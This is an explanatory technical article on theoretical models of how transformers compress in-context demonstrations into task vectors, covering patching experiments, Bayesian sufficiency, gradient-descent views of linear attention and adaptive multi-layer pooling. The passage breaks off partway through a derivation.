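# Theoretical models of how transformers compress demonstrations into task vectors

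## In-context learning, task vectors and synthetic tasks

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a large model will usually continue the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" with "Yellow". Each completed pair is a demonstration, and "Corn" is the query. The task, which is to give the typical colour of a food, is called latent because the prompt never states it and the model has to infer it from the demonstrations.

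In 2023 two research groups found that a single vector (an ordered list of numbers) inside the network often carries the latent task. When they copied this vector into another run of the same model, on a prompt with a query and no demonstrations, the model often performed the task. An internal vector with this effect is called a task vector. The finding was a little odd, since nothing in the design of these networks forces them to condense their examples. It led to theoretical work on how task vectors form, how much they can hold and when a network doesn't use one. Most of that work uses very small models and artificial tasks to keep the mathematics manageable.

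### Inside a transformer

Today's large language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words, word fragments or symbols such as the arrow) and keeps one vector for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each made up of attention and a feedforward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a model family from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors with 4,096 entries. Attention moves information between positions, using several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head scores how well the earlier positions match the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of vectors from those positions. The MLP then applies a nonlinear function to each position separately.

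Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, and the running total at a position has the name residual stream. At the last position of the prompt,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of its $j$-th attention head. After the final layer, a decoder turns the last position's vector into probabilities for the next token. In the colour prompt the last position is the arrow after "Corn", so whatever the network uses from "Apple → Red" has to reach that arrow through attention. It could arrive at any layer, and in pieces. A compact summary at one particular layer is only one of the possibilities.

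### Two findings from 2023

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the network works in two stages. The first $L$ layers at the final arrow condense the demonstrations into a vector, and the remaining layers apply that vector to the query. An ordinary run cannot test this, because the early layers can also attend to the query and the late layers can still attend to the demonstrations. The researchers therefore separated the stages by hand:

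1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and an arrow. Save the residual stream at that last arrow after layer $L$.
2. Start a new run on the real query alone, "Corn →".
3. When the new run reaches layer $L$, replace the vector at the arrow with the saved one and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

Patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. It is a causal test because, if the answer changes, the patched vector caused the change. The dummy query keeps information about "Corn" out of the saved vector. Blocking attention to the query instead worked poorly. Hendel and colleagues chose $L$ by accuracy on a development set, and the best value was at a similar middle depth in all three LLaMA models they used.

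The experiments covered 18 tasks with one-token answers, from letter manipulation to translation, grammar and factual recall, on seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The patched runs kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the models reached only 10–20% accuracy with neither demonstrations nor a patch. Results varied widely by task. In LLaMA 13B, the patched model scored 1.00 on turning present-tense verbs into the past, against 0.98 for the full prompt, but only 0.34 against 0.50 on naming the previous letter of the alphabet. In Pythia 2.8B, English-to-Spanish translation fell from 0.76 with the full prompt to 0.26 with the patch. A few tasks are hardly a test, since LLaMA 30B, for example, picked the first item of a list 96% of the time with no demonstrations.

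A second experiment kept the demonstrations in the prompt but patched in the vector of a different task. With demonstrations of "next letter" and the vector for "convert to uppercase" at the arrow, the model gave the uppercase answer 77% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it gave the patched task's answer 78% and 95% of the time. The late layers could have used the demonstrations to recover the original task, but mostly did not. Three pairs is a small sample, but this is better evidence than the first experiment that an ordinary run also depends on the vector, because the patched model in the first experiment had no demonstrations to use.

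It is less clear what the vector contains. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, using different demonstrations and dummy queries, and the vectors clustered by task. They also passed vectors directly through the decoder to see which words ranked highest. For French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B, the top words included "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. The same test in Pythia 12B gave mostly words like "in", "and" and "the".

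Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar result independently and by another route. They first averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to a prompt without demonstrations. At layer 12 of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, this produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. To find a stronger signal they looked for the attention heads that bring the task to the last position:

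1. For each head and each task $t$, average the head's output at the last position over many prompts that demonstrate $t$. Call the average $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$.
2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the outputs among the demonstrations, so that no rule links inputs to outputs.
3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
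4. Average that rise over all tasks and prompts, and keep the heads with the largest values: 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.
5. For each task, add up the average outputs of the kept heads, $v_t = \sum \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$.

The sum $v_t$ is the function vector for task $t$. Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way up the network. This raised GPT-J's accuracy, averaged over six tasks, from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no demonstrations and from 39.1% to 90.8% on prompts with shuffled outputs. Adding the average of the residual stream instead gave only 9.5% and 79.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy without demonstrations from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages count only queries that the model answers correctly given ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of the model's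 existing ability the vector recovers. The effect also carries over to ordinary sentences. After a phrase of the form 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the rate at which GPT-J produced an antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

The main numerical results of the two papers are not directly comparable because their methods differ. Hendel and colleagues replace the whole hidden state at one position with one from a single prompt, which discards any information about the real query that the early layers had already moved to the arrow. Todd and colleagues average the contribution of a few heads over many prompts and add it to the hidden state, which preserves the query's information. Later papers introduced more methods, and Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, point out that these competing notions of a task vector have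 sometimes led to contradictory results, and that researchers mostly justify a method by whether the intervention works. A method that works doesn't necessarily find one fixed representation of the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts and found that the two were nearly orthogonal.

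### When one vector is enough

Write $D$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $F(x, D)$ for the network's prediction. The network compresses its demonstrations if there are functions $A$ and $g$ such that

$$F(x, D) = g(x, v), \qquad v = A(D),$$

for every query $x$. The equation has content only under some restrictions. The vector $v$ has to stay the same length however many demonstrations there are, and it must not depend on $x$. For a claim about a real network, $g$ also has to be something the network itself computes, namely its remaining layers. In practice the equality is only approximate. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, count a task vector as formed when the error with the inserted vector comes close to the error with the full prompt and beats the error with no demonstrations.

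Whether a lossless $v$ exists at all is a question about the data, and statistics has a name for the condition. A summary $s$ of a sequence is predictive sufficient, as *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) sets out, if

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1} \mid s(x_{1:n})).$$

For tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the counts of heads and tails are enough, and the order of the tosses adds nothing.

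For in-context learning, the natural summary comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose that a hidden task $z$ generated every pair in the prompt, and that once $z$ is known the earlier pairs have no further bearing on the answer. Then the best possible prediction is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid D)\, dz.$$

The second factor, $p(z \mid D)$, is the posterior probability of each latent task given the demonstrations so far. The calculation has two steps, inferring the task from $D$ and then predicting from $x$ and $z$. This version of the formula assumes that the query alone gives no evidence about the task. A French word in the query does give some, but correcting for that requires only $x$ and the posterior, so the posterior is still a sufficient summary of $D$.

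A set of tasks from Yang and colleagues illustrates the formula. Inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and each task has the form $(a \cdot x + b) \bmod 1000$, where $a$ is 1, 2 or 3 and $b$ is 0, 1 or 2, giving nine equally likely tasks. If the first demonstration is 1 → 3, three tasks fit it ($a=1, b=2$; $a=2, b=1$; $a=3, b=0$), and the posterior gives each of them probability one third. For the query 10, the best prediction therefore gives 12, 21 and 30 equal probability. A second demonstration, 4 → 9, leaves only $a=2, b=1$, so the answer is 21. The probabilities of the nine tasks are a complete summary of the demonstrations for predicting the answer, however many demonstrations there are.

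The Bayesian account is older than the task-vector experiments. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) models each training document as a sequence with one latent concept. It proves that, when the concepts are distinct enough, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as demonstrations accumulate. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that fits the training distribution exactly, and leaves open what happens inside a network. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the network itself works in two steps, first encoding the task in its internal vectors and then applying a procedure specific to that task.

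On that reading, the task vector represents $z$, and it could encode either the whole posterior over $z$ or only a best guess. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses one letter for both the latent concept and the inserted vector, which fits a best guess more naturally. The distinction hardly matters after many demonstrations, but it does after the single demonstration 1 → 3, because a best guess gives one answer while the posterior spreads probability over three.

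### Synthetic tasks

Nobody can evaluate the Bayesian formula for GPT-J or Llama, because the tasks implicit in their training text and the frequencies of those tasks are unknown. Without a correct posterior to compare these networks with, researchers write their own data generator and train a small transformer from scratch on its output.

The most common generator is in-context linear regression, which *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) introduced as a test of this kind. For each prompt, the generator draws a new random weight vector $w$ and random inputs $x_i$, and sets $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. The prompt is the sequence $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{query}}$, the latent task is $w$, and the best predictor is ordinary least squares. If the outputs contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and $w$ comes from a standard normal distribution, the best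 predictor under squared error is ridge regression, $\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $Y$ lists the outputs. Yan and colleagues use six dimensions, so the final prediction needs only the six numbers in $\hat w$ from the demonstrations. A network that read the demonstrations one at a time without storing them would have to carry both $X^\top X$ and $X^\top Y$ forward, which takes 27 numbers.

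Other papers change the latent variable. Han and colleagues divide 16 weights into four fixed blocks of four and let only one block be nonzero. Once a network has identified that block, it has four weights left to find instead of 16. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the weight vector with a matrix $W$, so each output $y = Wx$ is a vector.

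Mixtures of Markov chains have no separate inputs and outputs. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. These probabilities are listed in a transition matrix. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) draw $K$ transition matrices over ten states, fix them before training, and generate each training sequence from one of them. The latent task is which matrix generated the sequence. Each earlier transition in the sequence acts as a demonstration, and the current state is the query. The experimenter sets $K$, the number of distinct tasks in the training data, which researchers call task diversity.

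Yang and colleagues use modular offsets, which have a short list of tasks and no noise, and a single demonstration identifies the task for all but a handful of inputs. Word-pair mappings are closest to the 2023 experiments. The prompt is a series of triplets such as "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", and the latent task is the relation between the words. Real words have no known best predictor, so in their mathematical analysis Dong and colleagues replace the first word with a random vector $x$, the second with $Wx$ and the arrow with a vector of zeros. The arrow therefore keeps its own position, which is where Hendel and colleagues took their vector.

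With a generator of this kind, the researcher knows the latent task behind every sequence, so they can check whether internal vectors group by task and compare the model's outputs with those of the known best predictor. Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 20-dimensional regression. Its normalised squared error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations, where least squares has no error, and 0.0006 with 40. They also ruled out recall of training tasks as the explanation. Training had used 32 million weight vectors, and the best match among them would have left an error of about 0.2. When they cut the training set to 10,000 weight vectors, the best match would have left an error of about 0.5, yet the model did about as well as before. The model was computing the rule from the prompt, which is task learning. In task retrieval, the model instead identifies which training task the prompt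 comes from and uses what its weights store about it.

In the Markov setting, both strategies have an exact formula. A retrieving predictor is given the $K$ tables, computes the posterior over them and uses it to predict. A learning predictor is given only the distribution that the tables came from, and predicts from the transitions it has counted in the sequence so far. Retrieval needs a shorter sequence to predict well, but it fails on a table from outside the training set. Gibson and colleagues define two versions of each predictor, one that uses transitions and one that uses only how often each state occurs. They measure how far a network's output probabilities are from those of each of the four predictors, throughout training and for many values of $K$. No such comparison is available for a pretrained language model.

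## Averaging the examples into one vector

The simplest way to turn any number of demonstrations into a vector of fixed length is to convert each one into a vector by the same rule and take the average:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda(x_i, y_i).$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $\lambda$, the embedding, is whatever function the network applies to a single pair. Transformers are well suited to this pooling because an MLP can compute $\lambda$ at each position separately and an attention head outputs an average. The average also meets both conditions on a task vector, since it has a fixed length and does not depend on the query.

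What the average reveals about the task depends on $\lambda$. For the nine modular tasks $(a \cdot x + b) \bmod 1000$, suppose $\lambda$ maps each demonstration to a vector with one entry per task, equal to 1 if the demonstration fits that task and 0 if not. Averaging over 1 → 3 and 4 → 9 gives 1 for the task with $a=2, b=1$, 0.5 for the two other tasks that fit 1 → 3, and 0 for the rest. A later layer can then identify the task from the entry equal to 1.

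Linear regression works with a much simpler embedding, $\lambda(x, y) = y\,x$, which multiplies the input by its output. As an example, we use $w = (2, -1)$ and four noiseless demonstrations.

| Input $x$ | Output $y = w \cdot x$ | $y\,x$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, −1) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | 3 | (3, −3) |

The last column adds up to (6, −3), so the average is $v = (1.5, -0.75)$, which is $0.75w$. For the query (2, 1), $v \cdot x$ is 2.25, and dividing by 0.75 gives 3, the correct answer. Averaging compresses the twelve numbers in the demonstrations into two.

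### One step of gradient descent

The idea that attention performs this calculation came from work on gradient descent, the standard procedure for fitting a model to data. It starts from a guess, computes how the error changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters some distance in the direction that lowers the error. For a guess $u$ at the regression weights, the error and its gradient are

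$$R(u) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (u \cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla R(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (u \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

At $u = 0$ the gradient is $-v$, so one gradient descent step of size $\eta$ gives $\eta v$. In the example, a step of size 4/3 gives exactly $w$.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out weights with which one layer of linear attention makes this step. Each demonstration is a single token holding $x_i$ and $y_i$ side by side, and the query's token has a zero where its output would go. The layer then works as follows:

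1. Score each demonstration by the dot product of its input with the query, $x_i \cdot x$. Linear attention uses these scores as they are, without the softmax.
2. Multiply each score by the demonstration's output $y_i$ and add up the products.
3. Scale the total by $\eta/N$ and write it into the query's empty slot.

For the query (2, 1), the four scores are 2, 1, 3 and 1. Multiplied by the outputs, they give 4, −1, 3 and 3, which add up to 9, and a quarter of that is 2.25, the same as $v \cdot x$. The two calculations agree because the query factors out of the sum, since $\sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot x) = \left(\sum_i y_i x_i\right) \cdot x$. With a softmax, the query does not factor out, because each weight depends on it through an exponential.

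Only the product of $v$ with the query reaches the query's token, so no activation in this layer holds $v$ itself for a researcher to patch into another prompt. The layer compresses its demonstrations in the mathematical sense that $F(x, D) = g(x, v)$, but it has no task vector of the kind that Hendel and colleagues extracted.

To see whether training arrives at these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noise-free regression with ten demonstrations in ten dimensions, drawing a new $w$ for every prompt. On 10,000 fresh tasks, the layer matched one step of gradient descent with a tuned step size almost exactly. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the hand-built ones, and the average of the two sets had the same error as either. When the researchers enlarged the inputs beyond the training range, the errors of the layer and gradient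 descent rose in the same way, which would be unlikely if the two algorithms were unrelated.

Two theoretical papers then proved that no other weights do better. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, study noisy linear regression with inputs from a standard normal distribution. They prove that the single-layer linear attention model with the lowest training error outputs $\eta \sum_i y_i\, x_i \cdot x$ (with a sum in place of the average, which only changes $\eta$). Even when the outputs come from a random neural network, the best single layer still takes one gradient step on a *linear* model. This suggests the embedding $y\,x$ is mostly a product of the architecture, which cannot use anything more complicated about the outputs. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient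 descent for in-context learning*, prove a similar theorem for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. In that case, the best layer rescales each direction before taking its step, which is known as preconditioning.

### Where one average falls short

Substituting $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ into the average gives

$$v = \hat\Sigma\, w, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top.$$

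The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ describes how the inputs in this prompt are spread out. In the worked example it is 0.75 times the identity, so a single rescaling was enough. Without the fourth demonstration, $v$ becomes (1, 0), which does not point along $w = (2, -1)$. For the query (0, 1), the answer would be 0 at any scale, when it should be −1. The three remaining demonstrations do determine $w$, but to recover it the network would have to multiply $v$ by the inverse of $\hat\Sigma$. As Mahankali and colleagues note, one layer cannot do this, because its output is at most quadratic in the inputs and a matrix inverse is a far more complex function of them.

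A single layer can store a correction that suits the typical prompt. In *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (2025), Letey derives that the prediction is $w \cdot x$ if the learned matrix equals the inverse of the covariance of the input distribution and the prompt is long enough for $\hat\Sigma$ to match that covariance. (Letey uses "task vector" for $w$, the hidden rule, not for an activation.) For shorter prompts, the best correction also shrinks the answer. For standard normal inputs with $r$ entries and no noise, the formula from Ahn and colleagues reduces to multiplying $v$ by $N/(N+r+1)$. With four demonstrations in two dimensions, the multiplier is 4/7, and the query (2, 1) in the worked example would get 1.29 when the right answer is 3. The layer has to use the same multiplier for every prompt, and most random sets of four inputs are less tidy than the ones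 in the table.

From this multiplier it follows that the squared error, as a share of what a constant guess of zero would leave, is

$$\frac{r+1}{N+r+1}.$$

For 20 dimensions and 40 demonstrations, this is 34%. Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer had an error of 0.0006 in the same setting, so it must have been doing something much better than taking a single average. Even with 400 demonstrations, a single average would leave an error of 5%.

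More layers can close much of the gap by taking more steps. Ahn and colleagues show that, if each layer only updates the output slot of the tokens, $L$ layers of linear attention carry out $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent. After the first step, each layer averages the inputs weighted by the remaining errors instead of the outputs. With the three demonstrations above and a step size of 1, the first guess is (1, 0). Its errors on the demonstrations are 1, −1 and 0, and the average weighted by these errors moves the guess to (1.33, −0.33). The third step gives (1.56, −0.56), and further steps approach (2, −1). The final prediction is still the query times one vector, but computing that vector takes several rounds of averaging. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, trained models with several layers did better than this, matching a variant of gradient descent that also transforms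 the inputs at every layer so that later steps converge faster.

How much depth helps depends on the length of the prompt relative to the dimension, $\rho = N/r$. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, calculated the error in the limit where $N$ and $r$ are both large. One layer leaves a fraction $1/(1+\rho)$ of the error, in line with the formula above. (They print the square of this, but their expression for the loss gives the unsquared value.) Very many layers leave $1-\rho$ if $\rho$ is below 1 and none if $\rho$ is above 1. At $\rho = 1$, one layer leaves half the error and a very deep network leaves none. The difference disappears as prompts get longer.

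The same holds when inputs vary unevenly but in the same way in every prompt, because the weights can store the correction. A network that relies on a stored correction breaks when the input distribution changes. If the unevenness differs from prompt to prompt, the weights can't store one correction for all prompts, and depth helps however long the prompt is. Unlike the next theory, this analysis assumes throughout that $w$ comes from a normal distribution and sets no limit on how much information passes from the demonstrations to the query in each layer.

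### Several rounds of averaging through a narrow channel

Raj and Reddy (2026), in *Adaptive inference and function vectors in deep transformers*, ask what a network gains from depth when each layer can pass on only a few numbers about the demonstrations. Each of the $L$ layers pools $d$ numbers, and the total $M = dL$ is held fixed. They compare pooling all $M$ numbers in a single wide layer with pooling them a few at a time over several layers.

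The pooled vectors accumulate. If $\varphi_\ell$ is the vector that layer $\ell$ produces, the network keeps the stack $\Phi_\ell = (\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_\ell)$, and the next layer computes

$$\varphi_{\ell+1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_{\ell+1}(x_i, y_i, \Phi_\ell).$$

Only the last argument of the pooling formula is new, and it lets the embedding depend on what the earlier layers computed. The query receives information about the demonstrations only through the final stack $\Phi_L$. Raj and Reddy call this stack a function vector, but in the terms used so far it is a task vector, because computing it does not involve selecting heads or averaging over prompts.

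In a transformer, attention would do the averaging. The MLPs would set the embedding for the next round and, at the end, turn the query and the stack into a prediction. The residual stream would have to keep the original demonstration and hold the stack in a separate part with at least $dL$ dimensions. Gibson and colleagues had already found that, in transformers trained on Markov chains, task vectors depend on attention and MLPs working together over several layers.

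The best choice of embeddings solves a dynamic-programming equation, which works backwards from the last layer. Let $V_L(\Phi_L)$ be the expected prediction error once the stack is complete. For earlier layers,

$$V_\ell(\Phi_\ell) = \min_{\lambda}\,\big\langle V_{\ell+1}(\Phi_\ell, \varphi)\big\rangle,$$

where $\varphi$ is the vector that the candidate embedding $\lambda$ would produce and the brackets average over the values it could take, given $\Phi_\ell$. In words, for every stack the network might have at layer $\ell$, the best embedding is the one that leaves the lowest expected error after all remaining layers have also done their best. Statisticians use the same equation to plan a series of experiments in which each result affects the choice of the next. The stack is a sufficient record for this purpose. Each earlier embedding was itself a function of the stack at that point, so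 the network need not remember separately which embeddings it used.

Solving the equation is usually too difficult, so Raj and Reddy turn to linear regression and restrict the embedding to the form $y\,A_\ell x$, where $A_\ell$ is a matrix with $d$ rows. They also let the number of demonstrations go to infinity and increase the noise in the outputs along with it, keeping $\sigma^2/N$ equal to a constant $\tau^2$. With standard normal inputs, $\hat\Sigma$ is then the identity, and the average becomes

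$$\varphi_\ell = A_\ell (w + \xi),$$

where $\xi$ is random noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every coordinate. So each layer takes $d$ linear readings of a blurred copy of $w$. The blur $\xi$ is the same in all layers, since they all average the same demonstrations.

These assumptions remove the benefit of depth found in the previous section, because further steps of gradient descent have nothing to correct when $\hat\Sigma$ is the identity. Any remaining benefit of depth has to come from the choice of readings. The budget $M$ also has to be smaller than the number of coordinates of $w$, since otherwise one layer could pass on all of $w + \xi$ and later layers could add nothing. The theory also treats the query separately: the demonstrations never attend to it, so no layer can tailor its readings to the question. Real prompts don't separate the query this cleanly, and they contain separators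 such as the arrow, which the theory leaves out.

### A normal prior makes depth useless

Suppose first that $w$ comes from a normal distribution with covariance $C_0$. Write $A$ for all the readings so far, stacked in one matrix. The uncertainty that remains about $w$ is the posterior covariance

$$C = C_0 - C_0 A^\top\left[A(C_0 + \tau^2 I)A^\top\right]^{\dagger} A\, C_0,$$

where the dagger marks a generalised inverse. The expected squared error on a random query is the trace of $C$, that is, the sum of its diagonal entries. The formula contains $A$, the choice of what to read, but not $\Phi$, the values that came out.

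If a coordinate has variance 1 and the noise has variance $\tau^2$, a reading changes the estimate of the coordinate, but the variance afterward is $\tau^2/(1+\tau^2)$ whether the reading was 0.1 or 3. The best reading for the second layer therefore doesn't depend on the result of the first, so a single layer could take both. With $M$ readings in total, the best choice is to read along the $M$ directions in which $w$ varies most, however the network divides them among layers.

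### A tree-shaped prior rewards it

The argument fails if the first reading can change which other readings are worth taking. Raj and Reddy build a distribution with this property from a balanced binary tree of depth $h$. Each internal node of the tree is one coordinate of $w$, so there are $2^h - 1$ coordinates. Each of the $2^h$ leaves stands for one possible $w$, and all are equally likely. The path to a leaf is a series of turns $s_1, \dots, s_h$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and

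$$w = \kappa\sum_{m=0}^{h-1}\alpha^{m/2}\, s_{m+1}\, e_{s_1\dots s_m}, \qquad \kappa = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha^h}}.$$

Here $e_{s_1\dots s_m}$ is the coordinate of the node reached after $m$ turns, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, makes deeper nodes count for less. The constant $\kappa$ scales every $w$ to length 1. Only nodes on the path have nonzero entries, and the sign of each entry gives the next turn.

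With $h = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ there are three coordinates and four possible vectors:

| Turns | Root | Node after + | Node after − |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0 |
| +, − | 0.82 | −0.58 | 0 |
| −, + | −0.82 | 0 | 0.58 |
| −, − | −0.82 | 0 | −0.58 |

Suppose the budget is two numbers. A single layer that reads the two coordinates with the most variance gets the root and one of the lower nodes, say the one after "+". If the first turn was "−", the second coordinate is empty and the second turn remains unknown. On average, this leaves a sixth of the squared length of $w$ unexplained, even with no noise. Two layers can recover both turns, because the first reads the root and the second reads the lower node indicated by the root's sign.

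A single layer can instead read the root and the sum of the two lower nodes. One of the two is always zero, so the sum is 0.58 or −0.58 and gives the second turn regardless of the first. Without noise, this works as well as the two-layer method. Even one number would be enough, because the root plus half of that sum takes a different value for each of the four vectors (1.11, 0.53, −0.53 and −1.11).

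The argument for depth is therefore that it reduces noise. The sum includes the noise of both lower nodes, though only one carries a signal. With $\tau = 0.3$, the sum has the wrong sign about 9% of the time, while a reading of the correct node alone has the wrong sign about 3% of the time. The two-layer method also needs the root reading, which has the wrong sign 0.3% of the time. The difference between the sum and the single-node reading grows further down the tree, because level $m$ has $2^m$ nodes and the sum includes noise from all of them.

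For larger trees this gives a depth at which each method loses the path. The fixed sums can follow it down to about level

$$m_{\text{sum}} \approx \frac{2\log(\tau/\kappa)}{\log(\alpha/2)},$$

and the layer-by-layer method to about $2\log(\tau/\kappa)/\log\alpha$. Raj and Reddy use $h = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, for which the two values are 2.8 and 5.6. Someone who knew the first three turns exactly would still be missing 12% of the squared length of $w$, and with six turns only 1.2%. Reading individual nodes in a fixed order is much less efficient, since the first three levels alone use up seven readings.

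Raj and Reddy's adaptive strategy of following the signs down the tree is not optimal, but it is simple enough to analyse and is enough to show a benefit from depth. Their fixed single-layer baseline has not been proven optimal either. They optimised it numerically over combinations of the level sums and the top 15 nodes, because searching all 255 coordinates would have taken too much computation.

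### Do trained networks find the method?

To test the theory, Raj and Reddy trained three linear attention models with the same budget $M$:

- Model A has $M$ layers, each of which pools one number, with an MLP in every layer.
- Model B has one layer that pools $M$ numbers, with the same kind of MLPs.
- Model C has one layer that pools $M$ numbers and no MLPs.

Models A and B also end with three stacked MLPs that decode the answer. Unusually, the demonstrations stay the same from layer to layer, and all tokens share an internal state. At each layer, the MLP uses this state to compute the key matrix, which determines what the attention heads extract from each demonstration. In an ordinary transformer, the key matrix is a fixed part of the weights. Model A's architecture therefore lets it adapt what it extracts to the current state, and the experiment tests whether it learns to do so.

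With a normal prior, all three models reached about the same error, as the theory predicts. These runs used 4,096 demonstrations per prompt because shorter prompts have an error floor that the theory omits, since it assumes infinitely long prompts. Even at this length, the floor was visible at large budgets.

With the tree prior, the three models had different errors. Each prompt had 512 demonstrations, and with $\tau = 0.1$ the noise in each output has variance 5.1, while the signal has variance 1, so a single demonstration gives little information. Model C matched the prediction for reading the directions of greatest variance, which is an error of 0.18 at $M = 8$ (a constant guess of zero has an error of 1). Model B matched the optimised fixed baseline, which is some evidence for that baseline, since training could have found something better and did not. Model A had a clearly lower error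 than either.

Model A did worse than the rule of following the signs, though. The researchers doubled the number of demonstrations and added layers to the MLPs, but neither change closed the gap. The training itself could be the cause, but they did not establish this.

To investigate how Model A achieved its lower error, Raj and Reddy also ran a patching experiment on an eight-layer version. They ran the model on a prompt generated from one leaf and saved the key matrix from every layer. They then ran it on a prompt from another leaf and, from some layer onwards, replaced its key matrices with the saved ones. If the readings were the same for every prompt, the replacement would have no effect. Instead, the error rose sharply when the two paths separated near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. It hardly changed when the leaves were close together, when the replacement began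 late, or when both prompts came from the same leaf. This is what one would expect if each layer's reading depends on the branch found so far. The patching experiments of 2023 replaced the summary of the demonstrations, whereas this one replaced the key matrices used to compute it.

The results could still depend on the special architecture, so Raj and Reddy repeated the comparison with conventional linear attention and with softmax attention. They limited each head to a single number and trained for 4,000 steps instead of the main runs' 40,000. Errors were higher overall, but the deep model again beat the shallow one with MLPs once the budget passed the point where fixed sums lose the path. Patching the keys in the conventional linear model gave a similar pattern.

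The softmax result is harder to interpret because a softmax head can weight the demonstrations differently for each query, whereas a linear attention head computes one average that every query shares. Restricting each head to one number therefore doesn't limit the total information in the same way, and the single vector $\Phi_L$ need not contain everything the query uses. Raj and Reddy report the patching experiment only for linear attention, so for softmax the evidence of adaptive reading is the difference in error between the deep and shallow models.

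## Separator tokens as weighted blends of examples

Hendel and colleagues took their task vectors from the arrow at the end of the prompt. The models in the previous section cannot explain why a vector forms there, because their prompts have no arrows. Dong and colleagues added arrows to the regression prompts and analysed what a linear-attention transformer would store at them. They propose that each arrow stores a weighted blend of the demonstrations, with a sum over the inputs and a matching sum over the outputs. If so, copying the vector into a new prompt should have the same effect as adding one demonstration.

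In June 2025, Dong and colleagues used the name Linear Combination Conjecture for the idea that a task vector acts as a single demonstration, formed as a linear combination of the original ones. For the version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they renamed it "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" and described the single demonstration as "distilled" from the originals. The new wording no longer requires a linear combination, which makes the claim easier to defend for a real language model but also harder to refute. The theorems are about linear transformers, where the blend is a weighted sum.

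### A prompt with arrows

The task is regression with vector outputs, $y_i = Wx_i$, where $W$ is a random $r \times r$ matrix that changes from prompt to prompt. Each demonstration takes up three tokens. With $N$ demonstrations and a query $x$, the prompt is

$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 & 0 & 0 & \cdots & x_N & 0 & 0 & x & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & y_1 & \cdots & 0 & 0 & y_N & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each column is one token. The upper half has room for an input and the lower half for an output, and the arrows start as zeros. The last column is blank, and the network writes its answer there.

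Write $X_\ell$ and $Y_\ell$ for the upper and lower halves after layer $\ell$. Each layer computes

$$X_\ell = X_{\ell-1} + \tfrac{1}{N} A_\ell X_{\ell-1} M S_\ell, \qquad Y_\ell = Y_{\ell-1} + \tfrac{1}{N} B_\ell Y_{\ell-1} M S_\ell,$$

$$S_\ell = X_{\ell-1}^\top C_\ell X_{\ell-1} + P_\ell.$$

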